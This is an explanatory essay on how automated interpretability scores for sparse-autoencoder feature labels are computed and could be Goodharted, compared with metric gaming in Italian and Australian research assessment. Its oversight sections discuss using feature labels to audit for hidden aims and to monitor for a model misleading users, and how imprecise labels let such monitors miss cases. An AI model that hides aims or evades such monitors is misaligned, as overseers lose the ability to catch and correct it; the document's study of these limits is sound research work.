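# How interpretability research can avoid optimizing its own quality metrics

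## How is an explanation of a neural network given a score?

Interpretability is the part of AI research that tries to explain what happens inside a trained neural network. This is difficult because of how networks are made. A developer picks the architecture, the data and a training procedure, and the procedure then adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network does its task well. For a language model, that task is predicting the next bit of text. Nobody writes down the rules that the network ends up following. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that in almost all cases the developers do not understand those rules either.

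One popular way to study a language model is to split its internal activity into a very large number of parts and have a second language model write a short description of each. A language model also grades the descriptions, and researchers use the grades to choose among descriptions and among the methods that produced the parts. People overseeing an AI system could in principle use the descriptions to check what it is doing and correct it, but a good grade may not make a description more useful to them.

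### Features and sparse autoencoders

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, every layer of the model computes a list of numbers, called its activations, and a neuron is a single entry in that list. Researchers looked at which texts give each neuron a high value and found that most neurons are "polysemantic", meaning that the same neuron responds to several unrelated things.

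The leading guess at the reason is the superposition hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction across many neurons, provided each concept appears rarely. In this literature, a feature is a direction or unit in the network's activity that researchers take to represent one concept. Sharkey and colleagues concede that nobody has a satisfying formal definition. *Position* (2025), which argues for using such features to discover unknowns, offers a workable test: a feature is interpretable if its values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept.

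The standard tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small extra network that learns to rewrite the model's activity as a few active features at a time. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, give a simple version in two lines:

c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = Mᵀc

Here x is the list of activations at one token, 512 numbers long in the smaller of the two models they mainly studied. The matrix M and the vector b hold what the SAE learns, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The result c is usually longer than x (twice as long in one of their main comparisons, so 1,024 entries), and each entry gives the activity of one feature. Each row of M is the direction belonging to that feature. The second line adds the active directions back together to get x̂, an attempt at reconstructing x.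 Training minimises

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

The first term is the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction. The second term sums the feature activities, which pushes most of them to zero, and the constant α sets the strength of this penalty.

One feature that Cunningham and colleagues found this way is active almost only on apostrophes. When they removed it from the running model, this mainly lowered the model's prediction of a following "s", which makes sense for words like "let's". Two other features in the same SAE also fire on apostrophes, one in words like "I'll" and one in words like "don't". So features can be much more specific than the concepts a person would have listed beforehand.

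The first two measures of an SAE's quality came from the two terms of its training loss. Reconstruction error is the average squared distance between x and x̂. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) divides it by the error of always predicting the mean activations, so that 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than the mean. Sparsity is the number of features active at a token, written L0. An SAE that may use more features at once can reconstruct more accurately, so researchers usually report the two measures together.

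Reconstruction accuracy and sparsity are easy to compute and need no judge, but they don't measure whether the features mean anything. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with one active feature per input could reconstruct everything perfectly by spreading features densely over the space, and those features would have no interesting structure. How faithful a reconstruction seems also depends on the measure used. Their largest SAE had 16 million features and was trained on GPT-4's activity. When they replaced that activity with the SAE's reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's training compute. The same SAE scored 98.2% on the more common measure, which compares the damage from using the reconstructions with the damage from setting the activity to zero. Zeroing the activity does so much harm that even a poor reconstruction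 scores well.

An SAE's features are unnamed directions, even when the SAE scores very well on both measures. Before anyone can use a feature, it needs a label, also called an explanation, which is a short text describing what the feature responds to. One label from Cunningham and colleagues is "legal terms and court case references".

### What oversight needs from a label

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve some other goal with it. These goals include monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous cognition, changing a model's internals to improve its behaviour, and predicting how it will act in new situations. Labels could help with all of these, but they would have to meet different requirements for each.

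An auditor who suspects that training has left a model with an aim its developers never intended might search the feature labels for signs of it. There may be only one relevant feature among a million, active on a tiny share of texts, so the average quality of the labels matters very little. That one label has to be correct and specific enough for the search to find it. If the feature is active when the model is misleading a user but its label is "formal business language", the auditor will miss it, even if the feature fires most often on formal business language.

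Monitoring uses labels differently. Someone picks a feature whose label names a dangerous state and sets an alarm to go off when the feature fires while the model is in use. If the label is slightly too broad, the feature will fire less often than the label suggests and the alarm will miss cases; if it is slightly too narrow, the feature will fire more often and cause false alarms. The label also has to be accurate on text unlike the text used to write it, because overseers usually worry about unusual situations.

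Engineers may also want to edit a model by turning a feature down to remove a behaviour, or by adding the feature's direction to the model's activity to encourage one, which researchers call steering. For this they need to know how the feature affects the output, and a label can accurately describe what activates a feature without describing its effect. For example, OpenAI's researchers noted that a neuron that is active on full stops might be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter, or might be adding one to a count of sentences. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) therefore uses one test for whether a label correctly describes which texts activate a neuron and another for whether it correctly describes the neuron's causal role.

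### The pipeline

Researchers used to write labels by hand. They looked at the texts that activated a neuron most strongly and wrote down what the texts had in common. This works for a few hundred neurons. But labeling the 16 million features of the GPT-4 SAE at one minute each would take one person more than 130 years of full-time work, plus the time to check the labels.

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), a paper from OpenAI, introduced the procedure that the field has used in one form or another ever since. It applied the procedure to neurons because SAEs for language models had not yet caught on. The procedure uses three models. The subject is the model under study, in this case GPT-2 XL, which is old and fairly small. The explainer writes labels for the subject's neurons. The simulator, more generally called the scorer, uses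 a label to predict when the neuron is active. GPT-4 was both the explainer and the simulator.

Researchers first run a large body of text through the subject model and record how active each neuron or feature is at every token. According to *Automated Interpretability*, a set of university course notes on the method by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), Bills and colleagues used 50,000 texts and kept the 20 that activated a neuron most. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) introduced the version for SAEs that most later work follows, and used 10 million tokens.

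Next, the explainer gets a selection of active texts and writes a label. A July 2024 blog post by EleutherAI, the research group behind the Paulo version, shows examples with the active tokens between markers. In one case, the marked stretches were "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye". A person or a decent language model would write "idioms" or something close to it. Paulo and colleagues gave their explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, 40 examples of 32 tokens each, with the strength of the activity listed after every example.

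An explanation depends on which examples the explainer sees. When Paulo and colleagues used only the most active texts, they got concise, specific labels that described those texts well but missed much of the feature's weaker activity. Sampling from the whole range of activity produced labels that covered more of it but were sometimes too vague to mean much. They did not find a setting that avoids both problems, and it isn't obvious that one exists.

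The scorer then receives the label and some new texts, without the feature's true activity, and predicts where the feature is active. A program compares these predictions with the true activity and returns a number called the explanation score, or in many papers the autointerp score. If the scorer can predict a feature's activity on new texts from the label alone, the label must contain real information about the feature.

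### Simulation

Bills and colleagues had the scorer predict a strength for every single token, and for this reason the score goes by the name of simulation. The comparison is a Pearson correlation, the usual statistic for how closely two lists of numbers rise and fall together. With true activations a₁, a₂ and so on, predictions p₁, p₂ and so on, and means ā and p̄, it is

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(pᵢ − p̄) / √( Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(pᵢ − p̄)² )

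where the sums run over all tokens of all the test texts together. The result lies between −1 and 1. Predictions unrelated to the truth give about 0, and a perfect match gives 1.

Suppose a text has five tokens and the feature's true activations are 0, 0, 8, 2, 0. The scorer uses the label to predict 0, 0, 10, 0, 0. Both lists have a mean of 2. The differences from the mean are −2, −2, 6, 0, −2 for the true activations and −2, −2, 8, −2, −2 for the predictions. The products of the paired differences sum to 4 + 4 + 48 + 0 + 4 = 60. The squared differences sum to 48 and 80, and the square root of 48 × 80 is about 61.97. The correlation r is therefore 60 / 61.97, or about 0.97.

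The scorer missed the weak activation on the fourth token completely but still scored 0.97, because the one large value dominates the sum. Predictions of 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 would give the same score, since r doesn't depend on the scale of the predictions. It does depend heavily on their position. If the scorer had put its 10 on the fourth token instead of the third, r would have been exactly 0, even though the scorer would have picked the right text and been only one token off.

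Most features are inactive on most text, so a random sample of texts may contain no activity to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore also reported a "top-and-random" score, computed on a mix of the texts that activate a neuron most and texts drawn at random. Later SAE papers also used this score. The mix saves money, but it tests the label largely on the feature's most clear-cut cases.

Atkinson and Feucht describe a second measure besides correlation, ablation scoring, as the paper's gold standard. It replaces the neuron's real activity with the scorer's predictions while the subject model runs, and measures how far the model's output shifts compared with fixing the neuron at its mean. This comes much closer to measuring what the neuron does. Ablation scoring took too much compute to run widely, and the two measures agreed reasonably well, so the paper mostly used correlation. The simulation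 score was therefore a proxy from the beginning, used because what matters is hard to measure.

In the first results, which OpenAI published for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, the vast majority of labels scored poorly. Just over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had a label scoring 0.8 or more, and most of those neurons were not very interesting. OpenAI warned in its announcement that even a high-scoring label might do very badly on unusual text, because it only describes a correlation.

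Neurons are polysemantic, so poor scores were roughly to be expected, and SAE features seemed a natural next thing to try. Cunningham and colleagues ran the same procedure on theirs. The first five features of one SAE, whose order is arbitrary, scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The −0.11 was for the label "actions performed by a subject or object", which is too broad to rule out much, and the 0.55 was for a label about the letter W. On average, SAE features still scored well above neurons and above directions from older statistical methods such as principal component analysis. The lead shrank in deeper layers and had nearly vanished by the last one.

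### Detection, fuzzing and purity

Simulation is demanding for the scorer and takes a lot of compute, because the scorer has to produce or assign a value for every token. Paulo and colleagues argued that most of this effort is misdirected. A typical SAE feature is active in less than 0.01% of contexts, so nearly all the information about it is in whether it is active, and the exact strength adds little. They therefore treat a label as a classifier that separates texts where the feature is active from texts where it is inactive.

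Recall and precision measure the two ways a classifier can go wrong. Recall is the share of active texts that the label picks out, and precision is the share of the texts it picks out that are active. In EleutherAI's example, a feature fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" has high recall and low precision, while "stop after don't" has high precision and low recall. EleutherAI found that simulation mostly rewards recall, so an overly broad label can still score well.

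In detection, the scorer gets the label and a handful of whole texts, and judges whether the feature is active anywhere in each text. One feature in the Paulo paper has a label about positions in American football, specifically the tight end. For a sentence about the Patriots' tight end Rob Gronkowski, one about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*, and one about eligibility for adverts, the right answers are yes, no and no. The scorer does not have to find the exact word, so the slip that took the simulation score from 0.97 to 0 would not lower the detection score.

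In fuzzing, some tokens in each text are marked, and the scorer judges whether they are the ones the label describes. With the football label, the scorer should answer yes when "tight end" is marked and no when "about" is marked in a sentence on offensive line coaches. A label that gets the word right but the context wrong can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection, so Paulo and colleagues recommend running both.

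A common way of turning the yes and no answers into a number is balanced accuracy. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, writes it as

BA = ½ (share of active items answered "yes" + share of inactive items answered "no")

A scorer that is right on 4 of 5 active windows and 4 of 5 inactive windows (short stretches of text) has a balanced accuracy of ½ (0.8 + 0.8) = 0.8. Balancing matters because test sets often have unequal numbers of active and inactive texts. EleutherAI drew 50 active texts and 20 inactive ones for each feature. On such a set, a scorer that called every text active would be right 71% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would be 0.5, the same as guessing.

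Other papers report the area under the curve, or AUC, for the same two tests. This is the probability that the scorer rates a randomly chosen active item higher than a randomly chosen inactive one, so again 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two papers may therefore use the name "detection score" for different quantities. The test items differ too. Chen describes fuzzing runs on Neuronpedia, a public website that stores labels and scores for many SAEs, with 20 active and 5 inactive examples. The active examples are 17-token windows cut around the feature's strongest activation. Other pipelines cut their windows elsewhere or use different proportions of active and inactive examples, and these choices affect how informative a score is.

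Purity comes from Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, and approaches the matter from the other side. The scorer rates ordinary texts by how clearly they express the concept in the label: 0 for not at all, 1 for partly, 2 for clearly. The program throws out the 1s and ranks the remaining texts by how strongly they activate the feature. If the feature is specific to its label, the texts rated 2 should fill the top of the ranking. The measure of this is average precision,

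AP = Σ (rⱼ − rⱼ₋₁) · pⱼ

with pⱼ the precision and rⱼ the recall when one counts only the top j texts as hits. Say five texts, from most to least active, have the ratings 2, 2, 0, 2, 0. Recall goes up at the first, second and fourth, by a third each time, and the precision at those points is 1, 1 and 3/4. Purity is then (1 + 1 + 0.75) / 3, or about 0.92. Had the strongest text been one of the 0s, the figure would have dropped a lot further.

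FADE has three more measures. Clarity measures whether new texts that a language model writes from the label activate the feature. Responsiveness measures whether ordinary texts that express the concept activate the feature more strongly than texts that don't. Faithfulness measures whether turning the feature up or down in the running model produces more of the concept in the output, so it is the only one of the four relevant to editing. Puri and colleagues show a feature that responds to the expression "under someone's belt" and has the label "belt". Purity and responsiveness are high because the label is close to the truth, but clarity is low because most sentences someone would write about belts don't activate the feature. An overseer who knows only one of these scores could badly misjudge the label.

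### The case for scoring this way

Cost is the plainest argument for automated scoring. Paulo and colleagues estimate that writing labels for a million features takes about $200 of computing, and that scoring them costs more. With Llama 70B scoring 100,000 features on 100 test contexts each, they estimate that detection would cost $588, fuzzing $676, and simulation either $3,600 or $18,700, depending on how it is run. At those 2024 prices, scoring all 16 million features of the GPT-4 SAE would cost about $94,000 with detection and about $3 million with the more expensive form of simulation. No research group could pay people to do the same job for anything close to $94,000.

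The scores also cover nearly all of an SAE's features. Each feature gets the same test, including those no researcher would have thought to examine, and one of those could well represent a hidden aim. However, a feature that never becomes active in the sampled text can get neither a label nor a score. In one SAE with 131,000 features per layer, Paulo and colleagues found that an average of 15% of the features never became active in their 10 million tokens. This fell to 1% with text closer to the SAE's training data.

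A scoring procedure is also easier to repeat than a private impression. The prompts and code are public, so a second group can run the same test on its own features. Cunningham and colleagues could compare SAE features with neurons because they scored both with the same procedure. Saying only that the features looked cleaner to them would have been a much weaker claim. The scores may still change when someone alters an incidental setting, but a fixed procedure lets researchers measure by how much.

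The scores also correlate with human opinion. Paulo and colleagues had people rate how well 81 labels fitted the texts, on a four-point scale and across 700 contexts. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings, was 0.69 between the human ratings and fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. This is decent agreement, but a person and the scorer could still rank many individual labels quite differently. Two members of the same team, Paulo and Belrose (2026), later took the stricter position in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* that human judgement is the gold standard and that a language model's rating counts only so far as it matches.

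Their own proposal doesn't use a label. The judge sees four texts that activate a feature and one that doesn't, and has to pick the odd one out. People chose correctly 64% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The correlation between human and machine results was 0.83, higher than for any of the label-based scores. This may well be a better way to grade an SAE, but it leaves the overseer without a label to search for or set an alarm on.

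*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) is quite critical of the scores given to labels, but it still calls automated scoring the most scalable approach to interpreting individual features and argues that the field should keep it. It is hard to disagree, because there are millions of labels to sort and so far no other method can do it.

Paulo and colleagues mention using the scores to filter out bad labels, train explainer models, tune the pipeline's settings, and spot an SAE that is poor overall. Chen says researchers commonly use these scores to compare a new SAE with older ones. In all of these cases, people repeatedly keep what scores high and drop what scores low. Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, gives some reason to worry about that.

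The common scores reward predicting a feature's activity on ordinary text, much of it picked because the feature fires strongly there. An auditor needs the one label that matters to be right, a monitor needs labels that hold on unusual inputs, and an engineer needs to know what an edit will do. Labels with higher scores could also be better for all three purposes. This is surely true at the bottom of the range, since a label that predicts nothing is unlikely to help anyone. But researchers choose between labels and methods that already score well, and it is unclear whether choosing the highest score among these still selects the labels that help people oversee the model.

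## What happened when science was managed by metrics?

Governments and universities faced a similar problem decades before interpretability researchers did. They have to decide whom to promote and which departments to fund, but nobody can read all the research, and papers and citations are easy to count. In Australia, paper counts began to affect university budgets in 1995. In Italy, since 2012, most scientists have had to reach set numbers of papers and citations before they can apply for a professorship. Several groups have studied how researchers in the two countries responded, and they disagree about much of it.

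### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The best-known warning about such measures comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks targeted certain measures of the money supply because those measures had tracked the rest of the economy well. Then the relationships broke down. The British economist Charles Goodhart found some of this unsurprising, given the oil shock and the inflation of 1973 and 1974, but the breakdown seemed worst for exactly the measures the banks had targeted. At a 1975 conference in Sydney he remarked that this fitted "Goodhart's Law", which says that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He recalled in *Goodhart's Law* (2018, reposted on a blog about central banking) that he meant it as a "humorous, throwaway line".

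The American psychologist Donald Campbell had presented a version of a broader argument in Hungary a year earlier, later published as *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). He proposed two laws. The more people use a number to make social decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will tend to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". In one of his examples, a teaching experiment in Texarkana, outside contractors earned more if pupils' test scores went up, and they taught the pupils the answers to questions on the final test. Another example was the share of crimes that a police force solves. Where officials pressed police to raise that share, a burglar could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, apparently including some he had not committed.

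Distorting a metric and damaging the research it measures are separate problems. If every professor starts citing their own papers twice as often, citation counts become less informative, but the research may be as good as before. The second problem arises when professors start doing worse research because it counts for more.

The more familiar wording of Goodhart's law, about a measure that becomes a target, comes from *'Improving ratings'*, a 1997 article by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern about the auditing of British universities.

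### Four ways for a measure to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four mechanisms that people tend to lump together under Goodhart's name.

In the regressional kind, the measure M is the goal G plus some noise:

M = G + noise

Choosing the paper with the highest M partly selects for noise. Suppose that G and the noise are independent and follow the same bell curve centered on 0. A paper with an M of 4 then has an expected G of only 2. Citation counts contain a lot of noise like this. Thelwall (2026), in *Large language models and responsible research evaluation*, gives the example of methods papers that are cited very often because they became the standard reference for a popular technique, even though similar alternatives existed. A committee that picks the most-cited papers will pick many of these. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this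 kind of failure as unavoidable with any inexact measure, but it is also the mildest kind. The paper with the higher count is still more likely to be the better one, and the committee just has to expect less of it than the count suggests.

The extremal kind appears when selection reaches values far outside the range where people first saw the measure work. A paper count is probably of some use for comparing two ordinary researchers in the same field, but it is much less useful at the top end. *Over-optimization of academic publishing metrics* (Fire and Guestrin, 2019) describes the spread of papers, mostly in physics, with more than 1,000 authors. The Italian professors studied in *The effects of citation-based research evaluation schemes on self-citation behavior* (Abramo, D'Angelo and Grilli, 2021) published an average of about 31 papers in eight years, but the maximum was 614, or about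 one every five days. A count of 614 probably measures something other than what separates a professor with 20 papers from one with 40.

Causal failure happens when the people who rely on a measure act on it directly, which changes how it relates to the goal. University league tables rely heavily on citation rates, and Thelwall warns that they can lead universities to hire academics for their citations or prizes rather than for what they would add to the university's own work. Papers a new professor wrote elsewhere raise the university's citation average as soon as the professor arrives. After enough hires like this, the average is a poorer guide to the research done there.

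Finally, the adversarial kind requires other people with aims of their own. Researchers who know that a committee will count papers can split one study into several. If the committee counts citations, they can cite themselves or agree to cite each other. Fire and Guestrin cite a survey by Fong and Wilhite with more than 12,000 responses across 18 disciplines. Most respondents disapproved of manipulating metrics, but many felt pressure to take part.

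Selecting the top-ranked items on a metric is enough to cause regressional and extremal failures, even if nobody cheats. Complaints about gaming metrics are usually about adversarial failures.

Fire and Guestrin looked for signs of this in data on more than 120 million papers. They found that author lists and reference lists had grown longer, papers had become shorter, and the number of publications had risen from under 1 million in 1980 to over 7 million in 2014. They conclude that paper counts and citation counts are no longer good metrics. The trends are real, but author lists and reference lists would also have grown if science had simply become bigger and more collaborative. It is easier to attribute such changes to metrics in a country that introduced them on a known date.

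### Italy: thresholds for professors

For decades, Italy's national competitions for academic posts were notorious for favouritism, and successive governments changed the procedures with little success. Law 240 of 2010 set up a national evaluation agency, ANVUR, and required anyone who wanted to become an associate or full professor to obtain national accreditation first.

For candidates in the sciences and engineering, ANVUR counted journal articles and citations and calculated the h-index, which is the largest number h such that h of a person's papers have at least h citations each. At first the threshold for each measure was the median among people who already held the rank the candidate wanted, and a candidate normally had to pass two of the three. Two of the measures depend on citations, so meeting this rule required passing at least one citation threshold. A committee of five then made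 the final decision. The first round, in 2012, drew more than 59,000 applications across all subjects.

ANVUR also counted self-citations. A professor who was a few citations short could supply them personally in the next paper.

Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich, in *Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation*, wanted to catch citation clubs as well, meaning groups of researchers who cite one another strategically. Nobody can spot a careful club by looking at each member's self-citations. They therefore treated the whole country as the author, and defined its inwardness as

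I = (S / C) × 100

C is the number of citations that a country's papers from a given year have received. S is the number of those citations that came from papers sharing at least one country with the cited paper. If Italian papers from some year have 1,000 citations and S is 300, the inwardness for that year is 30%.

Baccini and colleagues computed inwardness for the G10, which has eleven member countries. Between 2000 and 2008, Italy's inwardness rose by 1.82 percentage points, a little above the average of 1.24. Between 2008 and 2016, it rose by 8.29 points. Germany had the next largest increase, at 5.47 points, and the ten countries other than Italy averaged about 3.6. Italy moved from sixth place to second, behind only the United States, whose inwardness is naturally high because it produces so much of the world's research. Italy also had the largest increase in 23 of 27 research fields.

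International collaboration raises inwardness, because more countries then count as domestic. But it can't explain the Italian figures, since Italy ended the period with the least international collaboration of the European countries in the group. Another possible innocent explanation is that Italian researchers moved into narrower specialities and had fewer people to cite. Baccini and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence against this, but they find it implausible that such a shift happened in nearly every field at once, only in Italy, and just when the rules changed.

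Inwardness began to climb faster around 2010, slightly before the rules came in during 2011 and 2012. Their explanation is that a paper from 2010 goes on collecting citations for years, so a professor who changes habits in 2013 raises the figure for 2010. This is arithmetically correct, but it weakens the test, because a rise starting in 2009 or 2011 would have fitted the theory just as well.

Abramo and colleagues object to the measure itself. Every American citation to a joint Italian and American paper counts as an Italian self-citation, no matter who wrote the citing paper. Inwardness can also rise while domestic citations fall, if foreign citations fall faster. The data also include the humanities, where the rules didn't use citations, and scientists in private companies, who didn't need accreditation.

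Abramo and colleagues followed 15,037 professors in fields with citation thresholds, and compared 2008–2012 with 2013–2017. They counted a self-citation only when a professor's own paper cited another paper by the same professor. Many studies also count citations between papers that share any co-author, which can produce much higher rates. By that looser rule, one Italian researcher had a self-citation rate of 92%, but when Abramo and colleagues checked by hand, it was under 25%. The rest came from a prolific co-author.

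Self-citations per paper went up from 1.74 to 2.00. Some of that increase has nothing to do with the rules, because people have more old papers to cite as their careers go on. Abramo and colleagues therefore fitted a regression of the form

log(rate) = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + v

in which the rate is a professor's self-citations per paper in one year. The x's are things like the number of earlier papers, the number of co-authors, how specialised the person is, field, rank, and whether the year falls after 2012. The last term, v, absorbs whatever is peculiar to that professor and doesn't change over time. With all this held constant, self-citations per paper rose by 9.5%. Starting from 1.74, that is about one extra self-citation for every six papers.

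The size of the rise depended on what people stood to gain, though not as neatly as one might like.

| Group | Reason to want more citations after 2012 | Change in self-citations per paper |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant and associate professors without accreditation | Still had to pass | +15.0% |
| Full professors | Only to sit on accreditation committees | +9.9% |
| Assistant professors with accreditation | A later accreditation as full professor | +4.2% |
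| Associate professors with accreditation | None for promotion | +3.3% |

Self-citations rose most among the people with most to gain and least among those with nothing left to pass. But full professors, who were already at the top, had the second-largest increase. Using them as a rough comparison group shrinks the rise specific to people under pressure from 15% to about 5%. This comparison may understate the effect, because the pressure could have spread to full professors through shared papers. When a junior colleague cites earlier joint work in a new paper with a full professor, the full professor gets a self-citation too.

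In a simple before-and-after comparison, 58.9% of professors increased their self-citation rate, modestly more than the roughly half expected if rates had only fluctuated randomly. Only 22 of the 14,259 professors showed an extremely abnormal increase. This looks much more like many people citing themselves slightly more often than a few people cheating on a large scale.

Abramo and colleagues can't tell how much of the increase in self-citation was cheating. A professor who knows that citations count might pad a reference list, or might just become more careful about crediting relevant earlier work. They oppose excluding self-citations from the count because this would discard about ten citations that everybody had considered legitimate for each new, doubtful one. They also cite their earlier study, in which far fewer unproductive scholars became professors after the reform. The thresholds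 may well have done part of what the government wanted.

Together, the two studies are decent evidence that the Italian rules inflated the numbers. The country-level figures look dramatic but are hard to interpret. The more trustworthy professor-level figures are rather small. Neither study measured whether the research got worse.

Baccini and colleagues also suggest that the problem may not have an easy fix. Italy used three indicators and a committee of experts, and researchers still seem to have responded to the indicators.

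### Australia: money for papers

People usually cite Australia as evidence that metrics damage the work itself. From 1995, the government used publication counts in its formula for dividing research funds among universities. Butler (2004) calculated in *What Happens When Funding Is Linked to Publication Counts?* that one journal article brought a university about 760 Australian dollars in 1996 and over 3,300 in 2002, whether it appeared in *Nature* or in a journal that hardly anyone read.

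Butler sorted journals into four equal groups by how often other papers cited them, and tracked the universities' share of the world's papers in each. From 1981–85 to 1988–92, the shares barely changed, apart from a 22% rise in the third group. From 1989–93 to 1996–2000, they rose by 28% in the most-cited group, 15% in the second, 55% in the third and 100% in the least-cited group. Hospitals, government agencies and the national research organisation CSIRO were outside the formula, and their output showed no similar turning point. Newly created universities accounted for less than a third of the growth, and staff numbers grew no faster than before.

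Butler also compared this with Spain, where from 1989 individual researchers could earn a salary bonus for papers in prestigious journals. Output rose there too, in the journals where the Spanish government wanted researchers to publish. In both countries, researchers seem to have produced more of whatever earned money.

The more famous claim is that quality fell. Butler (2003), in *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications*, reported that Australia's share of papers in a major journal index had risen by 25% in a decade, while the citation impact of its research had declined relative to other countries. Its rank among 11 developed countries fell from sixth in 1988 to tenth in 1993, and it continued to fall further behind the country in ninth place.

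But the funding formula came too late to explain the drop. Universities started reporting their publications in 1993, and the counts entered the formula only in 1995. Australia had already dropped from sixth to tenth by then. Universities might have anticipated the change by a year or so, but that would hardly explain a decline measured from 1988. The formula could at most have contributed to the widening gap afterwards. In the 2003 article, though, Butler blames a broader "culture of evaluation", including the way universities shared out money internally, which is harder to date. A 1988 reform also turned colleges and technical institutes with little research experience into universities, which could easily have lowered the average for a while.

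Van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandstrom (2017), in *Perverse effects of output-based research funding?*, reject the claim about quality. They redid the analysis with longer time series and found that Australia's share of output and the quality of its research both rose after the government introduced performance-based funding. They also say Butler's conclusion is hard to find even in a reconstruction of the original data. The *Journal of Informetrics* published several replies alongside the paper, including Diana Hicks's "What year?" and Martin's *When social scientists disagree* (2017), which asks how to explain the two opposite conclusions.

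Part of the answer may be that averages and totals can move in opposite directions. Suppose a country publishes 100 papers with 10 citations each, then adds 50 weaker ones with 4 each. Total citations rise from 1,000 to 1,200 and the average drops from 10 to 8, though the original papers are no worse. Butler's journal figures fit this pattern, because the universities' share grew even in the most-cited journals, but more slowly than in the rest. Van den Besselaar and colleagues, however, say that quality itself improved. A smaller analysis by Xin Gu and Karen Blackmore offers some support for this. According to Campus Morning Mail's *Ranking on research output*, they looked at three Australian universities and found that people published more without moving to lower-status journals.

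Australian universities probably published more papers because papers brought in money. The evidence that their research got worse as a result is weak, and the best-known decline happened too early for the funding to have caused it. People who cite Australia as proof that metrics ruin science are relying on a result that has not held up well.

### What the reformers asked for

Three initiatives dominate the movement to use metrics more carefully. Supporters of the San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA) mainly want evaluators to judge an article by its content rather than by the journal it appears in.

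The Leiden Manifesto of 2015 accepts metrics and sets out ten principles for using them. Evaluators should use numbers to support expert judgement, choose them to suit the aims of the institution under review, and allow for differences between fields. They should avoid false precision, let the people under evaluation check the data, and judge individuals on their whole body of work. The manifesto also recommends using several indicators instead of one to protect against gaming. Baccini and colleagues think Italy's experience has shown that this advice is inadequate.

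The third is a 2022 agreement whose signatories form the Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment (CoARA). It is more of an institutional programme, with ten commitments and a five-year plan. The commitments include stopping inappropriate uses of the h-index and journal impact factors, and keeping university rankings out of the assessment of researchers.

Pölönen and Rushforth found in *CoARA by numbers* that 450 of Europe's 3,439 higher education institutions (13%) had signed the CoARA agreement by August 2025. Among research-intensive universities, which they defined as those in the Leiden Ranking, 52% had signed. Uptake was stronger in western and northern Europe than in much of the east. Overall, uptake has been quick for a voluntary agreement only three years old, especially as the universities that signed are mostly those where the pressure to publish is greatest.

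A signature is only a promise, though, so the number of signatures is itself a proxy and doesn't show whether hiring committees behave any differently. CoARA's members met at a conference in Copenhagen in December 2025, halfway through the plan. CoARA's *Reflections from Copenhagen* says the coalition must now work on a precise definition of success and on evidence to track progress, among other things. Without that definition, it would be difficult to measure the reforms' effect. For now, there is more evidence that metrics distort behaviour than that the reforms undo the distortion.

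### Language models as judges of research

Some evaluators may soon ask a language model to rate a paper's quality instead of using citations. Thelwall reviews the evidence, much of it from his own studies with ChatGPT, and reports that in most fields the model's quality scores agree with expert scores better than citation-based indicators do. The scores are also available immediately, while citations take years to accumulate. A single score means little because the models don't use the scale as experts do, but a ranking of many papers can be informative.

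Thelwall finds that all the Leiden principles still apply, but some are harder to satisfy when a language model does the grading. Nobody can trace how a model with billions of parameters arrived at a grade, and asking it for reasons may not help, because language models can write plausible justifications for poor decisions. ChatGPT gives higher scores to articles with longer abstracts and to some fields and countries over others, and it isn't clear whether these differences reflect quality. Thelwall proposes adding to the manifesto that evaluators should weigh the resources a method uses against its benefits, so that a minor evaluation doesn't use more than its importance justifies, and that they should respect copyright when they feed papers to a model.

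He also expects a new form of gaming. A researcher can raise a language model's score just by rewriting the paper, whereas raising a citation count requires getting a citation into print, in their own next paper or someone else's. Authors might start writing to score well with the models, and journals might adapt their style guides to match. Thelwall is warning about what could happen and does not report any cases of it. But an author could privately test a hundred versions of an abstract and submit the one with the highest score, which nobody can do with citations.

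### How far the comparison goes

A researcher who tries a hundred prompts for labelling features and keeps the one with the highest explanation score is doing something similar. The score, like a citation count, is a substitute for a judgement that people could make well but can't make a million times. Both agreed reasonably well with human opinion when people first checked them.

Regressional failure applies fully here. Some of the winning prompt's lead will come from luck or a quirk of the scorer, and that part is likely to grow as the researcher tries more prompts. Extremal failure also applies. People compared explanation scores with human ratings on fairly ordinary labels, and a long search for high scores may produce a label that isn't ordinary.

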